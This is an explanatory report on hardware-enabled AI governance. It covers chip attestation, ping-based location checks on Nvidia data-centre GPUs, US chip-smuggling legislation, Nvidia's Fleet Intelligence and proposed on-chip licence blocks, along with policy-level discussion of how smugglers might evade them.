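# Hardware-Enabled AI Safety Mechanisms on Inference Chips and Personal Devices

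## What the mechanisms are and what they assume about chips

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a computer chip, or attached to it, that report on, verify or limit how people use the chip. In AI policy, the term covers ways to prove what software a chip is running, count how much it computes, check where it is, and prevent it from working unless it has permission. Governments and researchers want to use them to enforce export controls, oversee the training of very large AI models, and check that parties to a future treaty comply with it.

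Simple hardware-enabled mechanisms are already common. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists several. iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. The policy proposals are more ambitious, and nearly all of them concern the data centre processors on which companies train large models. CNAS's definition covers only "mechanisms built into data center AI hardware". But AI also runs on phones, personal computers, and chips built only to run trained models. Whether the proposals would work on that hardware depends on what they assume about chips.

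### What an AI chip does

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with instructions for combining them with an input. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and an AI chip, or accelerator, does vast numbers of these operations at once. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which companies first built to draw images. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of the revenue from AI accelerators.

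Training sets the model's parameters. The developer feeds examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this for weeks. The chips have to exchange their results constantly, so they usually sit close together on very fast links. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for one leading model in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Inference means using the finished model. The parameters no longer change, somebody is usually waiting for the answer, and the job may need one chip or many, depending on the size of the model.

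A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens at once and stores intermediate results for each in the key-value cache. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) point out that prefill resembles training, because so much of it can run in parallel, and that decode is very different.

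The difference comes down to how often the chip can reuse a number after fetching it from memory. Take Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter it occupies 140 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip must read all 140 gigabytes, and it does about one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, or 140 billion operations. That is one operation per byte. Patel and Singh use a standard formula, the roofline model, for the speed a chip can reach on a given task:

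speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak rate of operations, B is the rate at which memory delivers bytes, and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte. A chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second and memory that delivers 4 trillion bytes a second needs 250 operations per byte to reach its peak. Decode performs only one, so the chip runs at 4 trillion operations a second, 0.4% of its peak, and produces about 29 tokens a second. Faster arithmetic would not raise that token rate. In the prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, the chip uses each parameter for 1,000 tokens per read, so arithmetic sets the limit.

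Real services do better than this because a server can answer many users together, so that one read of the weights serves all of them. With large enough batches, computation can become the limit in decode too, according to the modelling in *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips. But batching does not help with the key-value cache, which is separate for each user. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of about 43 gigabytes per user when the text reaches 128,000 tokens. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for inference, estimates that decode in another model, Qwen3, needs roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill.

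Designers of inference chips therefore care a great deal about memory. DRAM is ordinary main memory. HBM is a fast, stacked form of DRAM that sits beside the processor, and SRAM is much faster and smaller memory on the processor itself. Ma and Patterson report that one measure of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A chip meant for decode can instead favor memory bandwidth and use modest arithmetic speed. This matters for policy because a central measure in the US export rules, total processing performance (TPP), does not include memory speed. TPP is peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used.

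### The mechanisms

A root of trust is the part of a chip that its other security checks depend on. It contains a secret key that the manufacturer fixes in the hardware. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that Nvidia fuses such keys onto the H100. Anyone who extracted the key could forge the chip's signature.

Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about its identity and the software it has loaded. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the reported software with an approved version, without relying on the owner's account of the hardware or software.

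A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. Together with attestation, it could let a developer show a regulator that a training run stayed below some limit without revealing the model or the data.

Usage metering means counting the computation a chip performs, either to report the total or to enforce a cap. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest of the available options against someone who wants to cheat.

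Location verification checks whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be. The leading method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a message from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Under remote licensing, a chip's operation depends on a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews. When the licence runs out, after a set time or a set amount of computation, the chip slows down or stops. The literature also uses the terms "operating licence" and "offline licensing".

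These mechanisms are at very different stages of development. In April 2026, Ansari graded 20 mechanisms and judged that software location checks need engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari rated on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licences as plausible ideas without working prototypes.

### Where the proposals came from

The proposals developed alongside US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it tightened the rules and asked for ideas for hardware features that would limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models. Chips with such features might be exempt.

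CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". It proposed a hardened security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips, which would block any chip that lacked valid, up-to-date firmware or, where required, a current licence. It estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate security in 18 months to four years. Ten days later the research institute RAND published a paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. Its subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from two export-control categories. Ansari describes two designs from the RAND work. One cuts a GPU to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The other allows chips to exchange data at high speed only within a fixed, pre-authorised group.

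The people behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, were mainly concerned with verifying treaties. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) presents the idea with two conditions. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a design in which a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds each AI chip and contains a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. A quorum of authorised parties would sign each rule change. These parties could include rival governments that cannot agree on a neutral inspector, and the hardware would take the inspector's place.

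In the 2024 version of the design, tampering destroys the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) made that optional, along with all automatic enforcement, so that states could adopt the hardware for verification only.

Export control is still the purpose closest to becoming law. Exporters check buyers against a blacklist, but CNAS observed in December 2024 that a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act in response. It is one of three chip-security bills that could go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's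 Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). The Act may not require anything inside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 as letting the Commerce Department choose between signals from the chip, on-site audits and other methods.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari complains that under both, regulators have had to rely on developers' own figures. Metering would give regulators an independent technical means of checking those figures.

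### Five assumptions

The export-control papers and the treaty papers have different aims but assume much the same conditions. Five of these conditions matter when the chip is not a training GPU.

1. *The chips that matter are few in kind and easy to identify.* O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure for 2023: high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced. Rules for so small a class would barely touch the rest of the computer industry. The boundary was never quite clean, though. The same authors mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs and connected them to train models, in breach of the company's terms. CNAS wanted the mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, and allowed in January 2024 that limited versions might be useful on consumer GPUs if these came under export control.

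2. *A few firms that governments can reach design and make them.* Nvidia leads in design and TSMC, in Taiwan, in manufacture, while ASML, in the Netherlands, supplies essential machines. A handful of allied countries could therefore put a mechanism into every advanced chip, if they agreed to. Ansari thinks this position may not last. After the 18 months to four years of development, Ansari allows about four more years for the new chips to become widespread, since a requirement on new hardware does nothing to the installed base, meaning the chips already sold and in use. China may be making far more of its own by then. How soon is in dispute: Ansari quotes one assessment that puts Chinese manufacturing "generations behind" in key segments, and another that finds its chips approaching parity with recent Western designs.

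3. *They sit in large, connected data centres.* A building with 100,000 GPUs in it draws a great deal of power, gives off heat that infrared imaging can pick up, and has a door for an inspector to knock on. CNAS counted on some form of inspection, and on records of who owns each chip. Limits on networking also make sense only if training needs a big cluster. That may be changing. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to work that Ansari cites, though nobody knows whether the method can keep up with the leading models.

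4. *The amount of computation tracks the risk.* This is the reasoning behind the thresholds in law and behind most uses of a meter. It has known weaknesses. CNAS itself wrote that a given dangerous capability takes less and less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. Adapting a finished model typically costs under 1% of the computation that went into its original training, and a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. A developer can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total, and Ansari finds no comprehensive framework for governing computation of that kind. Then there is the problem of purpose. If someone uses a model to search for security holes, Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025, the hardware cannot tell whether the aim is to repair them or to exploit them.

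5. *Whoever holds the chip cannot cheaply defeat the mechanism.* Much depends on "cheaply". Existing security features on commercial chips are not typically designs for this purpose: CNAS warned that they offer little assurance against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari separates three kinds of opponent. Companies that want to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly attack the software. A well-funded criminal group could buy equipment that reads secrets from a chip's power use or upsets its checks with voltage spikes. States can open a chip and rewire it, but doing so thousands of times over would be implausibly expensive, so the greater danger from them is a hidden flaw inserted at the factory. On this view a mechanism works if cheating costs companies and criminal groups more than complying does, and if a state that cheats leaves traces. Traces are of use only if somebody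 comes to look, and so this assumption leans on the one about data centres.

Petrie and colleagues conceded in 2025 that FlexHEGs could probably govern only the most compute-intensive frontier of AI development, because determined actors would always find some chips outside the system. They saw one way to extend that scope: the hardware could encrypt a model so that it ran only on approved FlexHEG chips, and the rules would then still apply when the model was in everyday use. This works for models that are trained inside the system and whose developers keep the weights closed.

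### Where AI now runs

In January 2026, Ma and Patterson wrote that no GPU or TPU, Google's comparable chip, had been "designed solely for LLM inference". By October, Jon Peddie Research (2026), a firm that follows the graphics and AI chip industry, was listing Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX inference accelerator among the quarter's main products and describing memory as the metric that matters. It counted 154 suppliers and 295 AI processors in ten families, including chips for cars, robots and other devices as well as for data centres. Alibaba's chip unit was shipping a new processor, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was moving towards its own inference chip. The market may still be concentrated, since many of the suppliers are small and Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training into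 inference. Even so, the variety of chips casts doubt on the assumption that only a few kinds are relevant, and the Chinese products cast doubt on the assumption that governments can reach the makers. The assumed link between computation and risk is also in doubt, because peak arithmetic is a poor guide to what a chip can do in decode. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference accelerators like the Groq 3 LPX are still mostly in data centres.

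Some models run on personal devices instead of in data centres. Jon Peddie Research reports that MediaTek and Qualcomm, which design phone chips, pushed agentic AI into premium smartphones during 2026, and that Nvidia shrank its Blackwell design for robots. Such devices have far less memory. Ma and Patterson write that HBM is not feasible in a phone, and that mobile devices run models with many fewer weights and shorter texts. Serving a single user is easier, however, and compression greatly reduces the memory needed. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but methods that Patel and Singh review store each parameter in about four bits, which reduces the total to roughly 4 gigabytes with little loss of accuracy. Llama 3 8B is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. Personal devices weaken the assumption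 about data centres. They also weaken the assumption that the relevant chips form a small, distinct class, because an ordinary phone or laptop now has one, and the assumption that computation tracks risk, because one person's use is tiny next to any legal threshold. The chip's owner has it at home, with unlimited time and no inspector. Yet some of these mechanisms already work every day in phones. CNAS's example of a highly reliable one is Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, which most owners have little reason to attack because it helps to deter theft.

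## Nvidia's data-centre GPUs: attestation and location checks

Most people who proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms had in mind Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, or one of its successors. These chips already have a root of trust and can produce attestation reports. Nvidia added these features to sell "confidential computing" to customers such as a hospital that rents GPUs in someone else's building and wants proof that the building's owner cannot read its data. The features were not designed for regulators and only partly meet their needs.

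### Attestation on the H100

At the factory, Nvidia burns a private key into tiny fuses on each H100 and signs a certificate vouching that the matching public key belongs to a genuine H100. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature, which anyone can then check with the public key. The private key is supposed never to leave the chip.

When the chip starts up, code that nobody can change after manufacture checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. Firmware without a valid signature does not load. The chip also computes a hash of each piece of firmware as it loads. A hash is a short number calculated from the firmware, and changing even one bit of it gives a completely different hash. These hashes and a record of certain settings, such as whether debugging access is off, are called the chip's measurements.

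An outside verifier then sends the chip a random number. The chip puts that number and its measurements in a report, then signs the report. Without the random number, an owner could record one valid report and replay it indefinitely. The verifier traces the certificates back to Nvidia, checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and checks the signature. It then compares the measurements with the reference values Nvidia publishes for each firmware and driver version. Customers can run the verification software themselves or use Nvidia's service.

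The GPU's signed report is only half of the check, because an H100 needs an ordinary processor, from a company such as Intel or AMD, to run the operating system and the driver, the program that sends work to the GPU. For confidential computing, the processor must keep both in its own trusted execution environment, which has a separate signed report, and the driver then sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU. A complete check needs both reports, and forging either one makes it unreliable. Researchers with physical access to the machine have already broken the processor's half of the check.

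A valid pair of reports shows that a genuine H100 responded a moment ago, in a known mode and with firmware that Nvidia approved, but not which model the chip was running. The driver sends programs and weights to the GPU after start-up, and the GPU's measurements do not include them. A developer could partly fill this gap by running a program in the processor's protected area that hashes the weights file as it loads. The verifier could then recognise an exact copy of, say, Llama 3 70B. But changing a single parameter changes the hash, so the verifier would not recognise a lightly adapted copy and could not tell from the hash what that model can do.

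The measurements also don't show who sent the prompts or what they wanted the answers for. Confidential computing makes this harder to find out, because it hides the customer's work from the data centre's operator, which would otherwise be well placed to notice misuse. The owner can decline to take part, since an H100 works just as well if nobody ever requests a report or if someone unplugs the network cable.

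### From one GPU to a rack

Nvidia's confidential mode at first covered only a single GPU, but large models run on several. Even Llama 3 70B, at 140 gigabytes, needs two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Nvidia then extended the mode to all eight GPUs in a server, provided one customer takes the whole server. In this setup the GPUs and the switches between them all produce attestation reports, but data passes between GPUs unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection inside the machine. Blackwell, the next generation of chips, can encrypt NVLink traffic too. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend confidential computing to a whole rack, with 72 GPUs, their companion processors and the links between them.

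A rack of that size can hold a model with trillions of parameters, which is enough for most inference. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would fill almost 1,400 such racks, which exchange data over a separate network. On that network, the operator's own software has to encrypt the traffic and check each machine. Each report also covers only one chip, so a regulator could collect 100,000 valid reports and still not know whether the chips had worked on one model or a thousand. The protection therefore covers inference more completely than training, although the treaty papers proposed it mainly for training.

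### How a ping limits where a chip can be

The attestation report doesn't include the chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reviews three ways to determine it. A satellite receiver such as GPS can be accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but it works badly indoors, and equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal. Nearby mobile masts and wifi routers can place a device to within 50 to 500 metres in most cities, but the chip would typically need an antenna and the protocols are insecure. The third method is to time how long a message takes to travel. This is far less precise, with errors from about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but it is much harder to fake and probably needs no new hardware. It can be precise enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in.

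A ping-based check is attestation with a stopwatch. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock. If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal travels no faster than *v*, then:

distance ≤ v × t / 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 12 milliseconds. Light travels at 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so the signal can have covered at most 3,600 kilometres there and back, and the chip must be within 1,800 kilometres. The speed in ordinary glass fibre is roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, which would lower the limit to 1,200 kilometres. A cautious verifier would use the 1,800-kilometre limit, because radio links and some newer hollow-core fibres carry signals at close to the vacuum speed.

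A landmark in Singapore would be near the large data centres of southern Malaysia and about 2,000 kilometres from Sanya, at the southern end of the Chinese island of Hainan. A chip that replies to it in 12 milliseconds is therefore not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, whether the verifier assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum or at the slower speed in fibre. A reply from Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds at the vacuum speed and 26 in ordinary fibre.

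The method is useful because a chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light would carry it. Interfering with the timing can therefore only make a chip look farther from the landmark than it is, whereas a smuggler needs it to look closer. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since a chip that takes 40 milliseconds might be in Shenzhen, or it might be in Malaysia behind a congested connection. Working out where an unknown chip is remains difficult, because its owner can distort the estimate by adding delay. IAPS distinguishes this from the easier problem of showing that a chip is outside a restricted country, and thinks that this narrower feature is probably worth adding as soon as possible.

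A verifier that estimates distance from typical network speeds can pass a chip that is too far away. Messages usually travel more slowly than the physical limit because they take detours and wait in queues. Suppose traffic in some region typically covers 60 kilometres for each millisecond of round trip, where fibre would permit 100, and the verifier concludes that a chip with a 12-millisecond reply is within 720 kilometres. IAPS warns about owners who use dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries nobody else's traffic. With a straight enough run of it, an owner could be almost 1,200 kilometres away and still pass. It is safer to keep the physical limit and add landmarks closer to where the chips should be. Each millisecond that the chip spends on its signature also adds 150 kilometres to the cautious limit.

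These checks depend on the chip's private key staying secret. If a smuggler could copy the keys out of a thousand H100s, the chips could go to China while one cheap computer in Malaysia promptly signed every reply with a valid signature. While the key stays inside the chip, the random number has to travel to wherever the chip is and back. The key is also on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so nobody can leave the security part in Malaysia and ship the rest. Each chip has a different key, so a thief would have to extract them one at a time unless a flaw in Nvidia's design exposed them all.

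### What CSET concluded

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined whether these checks would help officials enforce export controls. *Tracking AI Chips* compares the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The rankings differ by criterion; GPS, for example, is the most accurate method but among the easiest to fake. Repeatability matters because a server can be moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen within a month.

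CSET considered ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible ways to verify chips' locations. It found pings more robust than other electronic location methods, inventory software, and inspections by mail or video. Pings are also more cost-effective than physical inspections, and this advantage should grow as companies install more chips. CSET recommends using pings to check all the chips and physical inspections to follow up on suspicious cases.

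IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET is more guarded, calling the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". These views need not conflict, because CSET's recommended system also includes inspectors, who have to visit data centres in other countries.

CSET proposes introducing the system in two steps. At first, each responsible company would choose its own form of location verification, so that the industry could develop and test several. After a trial period, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, could make one or more of them compulsory or leave the choice open. In both steps, a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, would keep track of where each chip ought to be and check that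 it was there, even after several changes of owner. This avoids relying on each holder to report on its own chips, since the last holder may be the smuggler. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also wants a BIS-certified third party to run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results.

IAPS also argues for a central registry, and describes a similar system that already exists for mobile phones. Every phone has an identification number, and when a phone joins a network, the operator can check that number against a list of stolen phones and block the phone if it is listed.

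CSET gives location verification qualified support. It says the method would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Several follow from how the method works. A smuggler can keep chips off the internet, because a model can run on an isolated network. The landmark cannot distinguish a smuggled chip that has gone silent from one that is broken, in storage or in a legitimate data centre with no outside connection. An alert comes only after the chip has been moved, when it may have been in China for weeks, and does not help recover it. Chips already in the field need new software, which smugglers have no reason to install. If a Chinese company rents time on a chip in Malaysia, the chip passes every check because it has not moved.

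Other attackers want to keep their chips connected and send false replies. IAPS expects moderately and highly capable attackers to find ways of manipulating delay-based checks. It still thinks the checks would deter most adversaries, and that with a central registry, large-scale cheating would be impractical for most non-state groups. That seems right for someone who wants to resell servers at a profit, but a government that wants a few thousand chips for its own laboratory could keep them offline.

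### The smuggling and the bill

Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

Two criminal cases from March 2026 suggest the scale of chip smuggling. In one, described in California Insider's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, prosecutors in Georgia accused three people of conspiring in 2023 to send AI chips to China through Thailand. The case centred on an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, and 600 of the servers contained a controlled chip. In the other, the Justice Department charged three men with ties to the server maker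 Super Micro, including a co-founder, in a smuggling case that Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) describes as worth billions of dollars. No court had yet tested the charges in either case. Both concern complete servers that went through intermediaries, a kind of movement that a location check could reveal.

As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act covers the export-control categories for advanced AI chips (3A090 and 3A001.z) and for computers that contain them (4A090 and 4A003.z), so the performance thresholds in those categories determine which products it covers. Its requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, or to chips already abroad until they are re-exported or transferred.

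The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on these products. In the text that Rehman quotes, the definition is broad enough to include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the product, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. That last condition more or less rules out waiting for a new generation of chips, so the likely options are audits and software for the chips that Nvidia already makes.

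The bill also bars the department from requiring a kill switch, a feature that would let somebody disable a chip remotely. Early plans went further. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, said in 2025 that regulators should write rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Nvidia objected strongly to any feature that could disable a chip. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch or backdoor would be a permanent flaw for hackers to find, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber compared it with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s whose built-in government access turned out to be exploitable. His argument carries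 weight against a disabling switch but much less against a signed reply to a ping, which gives an attacker no control over the chip. Location tracking has still raised concerns abroad. Shortly before Reber's statement, Beijing had summoned Nvidia to discuss tracking and other alleged risks in its H20 chip, as Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported.

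Rehman, who supports the bill's aim and disclaims legal expertise, objects to its call for "periodic" audits because an owner who knows the date can move anything incriminating off the site before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors come at random or at very short notice for this reason. Rehman also thinks a year is too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the bill on technical grounds. In March 2026 it called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations had made a similar case in an earlier letter, asking for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called this a Catch-22 because the associations were opposing the deployment that would provide the validation.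 It added that prototypes already run on H100s, and that a location check would be a small addition to the temperature and power data the chips routinely transmit. In response to concerns about data centres with no outside connection, it said that the bill mandates no particular technology and that on-site audits would be enough.

In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had agreed in private that the company could implement the tracking requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes Foster as saying that "they never put anything in writing", but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster did not ask why the company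 was not adopting such tools voluntarily, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This is one side's account of an unrecorded conversation, from a politician who wants the bill to pass, but it is consistent with an earlier Nvidia statement, quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

The bill has met little open resistance in Congress. The House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In June its sponsor, the Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment opens with a Commerce Department assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them (House Rules Committee, 2026). It refers to chips illegally "diverted or accessed", so it is not limited to physical smuggling. By July the Senate's defence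 bill was also likely to include the Act, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among the negotiators. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that he signalled support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. A day later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Act in the defence bill and might release the final text within days. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

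### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia built its own location check before its trade association called mandates for such checks potentially infeasible. Reports in December 2025 described an optional software update that would let customers monitor GPU performance and would also indicate which country the chips were in. The software relies on the GPU's confidential computing features, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl* (Szkutak, 2025) explains that the communication delay between servers gives a rough idea of where a chip is. Nvidia released the product as Fleet Intelligence. At the time, the company confirmed that it could indicate a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

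A year later Nvidia was describing Fleet Intelligence as an anti-smuggling tool. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's appearance in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud providers outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The software lets these customers verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by BIS, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also said that it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide, and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to the chief executive and the board.

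The announcement weakens the case that location checks are infeasible. If the software runs on 100,000 GPUs in working data centres, the remaining technical doubts, which are substantial, are about security and coverage. Until now, customers installed Fleet Intelligence by choice, and a company that planned to divert its chips would not have volunteered. Their experience therefore shows that honest customers can run the software, but gives very little evidence of how well it works against dishonest ones. The 100,000 GPUs are also less than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that smugglers took into China in two years, according to the estimate Tavenner cites. The new requirement will cover the neoclouds, but the announcement does not extend it to other foreign buyers, such as the shell companies that CNAS described.

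It also leaves Nvidia in charge of a system that could reduce its sales, the conflict of interest that CSET wanted a third party to remove. Huang's account of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, shows both this problem and the value of human inspectors. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after visits to the customer's data centres. According to Mollman, Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let the visitors inspect certain boxes. Huang also said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. The visitors noticed from the customer's behaviour that something was wrong, whereas a ping would have revealed a problem only if the chips in question had been running the software.

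Even so, data-centre GPUs are well suited to periodic checks. An eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and moving a few hundred of them to another country takes days at least, so a daily check is enough. If a regulator tracked three million exported GPUs, one ping a day from each would come to about 35 a second, which a few ordinary computers could handle. If one chip in a thousand failed to respond in a given month, inspectors would have 3,000 to look for. Those would fill 375 servers, many of them in the same buildings, at addresses the seller has on file. Owners lose money when a server that costs as much as a house sits idle, so servers in commercial data centres are switched on and connected nearly all the time. A week without a response is therefore unusual enough to justify sending an inspector.

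## Proposals to meter and license computation on the chip

With a meter on the chip, a regulator could learn how much the chip computes, which a location check doesn't measure. A smuggler can also avoid a location check by keeping the chip offline. That would not work if the chip needed a licence to run, because it would stop when it received no new licence. Several researchers have worked out how to build such features, mostly with training in mind.

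### Licence blocks spread across the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. James Petrie is also the first author of the FlexHEG reports. Each block controls some simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as addition, or a switch that sends data left or right. The block works through these steps:

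1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip's owner passes this number to whoever issues licences, which could be a regulator or a group of governments.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
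5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the function stops until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The block holds only a public key, so an attacker who opens the chip finds no secret to steal, whereas a location check depends on keeping the chip's own key secret. The risk lies instead with the issuer's private key. Someone who stole it could license any chip, and someone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable every chip. Petrie therefore suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence.

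To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the functions they control. A focused ion beam can cut and reconnect circuits, but the features of advanced chips are smaller than most common beams can resolve, and each chip would need thousands of edits. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with perhaps $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, and resisting a state is a more ambitious goal. Ansari points out that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof boundary around them.

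The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures accounts for most of a block's 40,000 or so transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100

Apple's A17 Pro, the processor in the iPhone 15 Pro, has 19 billion transistors. 10,000 blocks would take up 2.1% of them, and cutting the number to about 2,400 would bring the share back to 0.5%. An attacker would still have to alter 2,400 circuits, so lack of space is not the obstacle on a phone.

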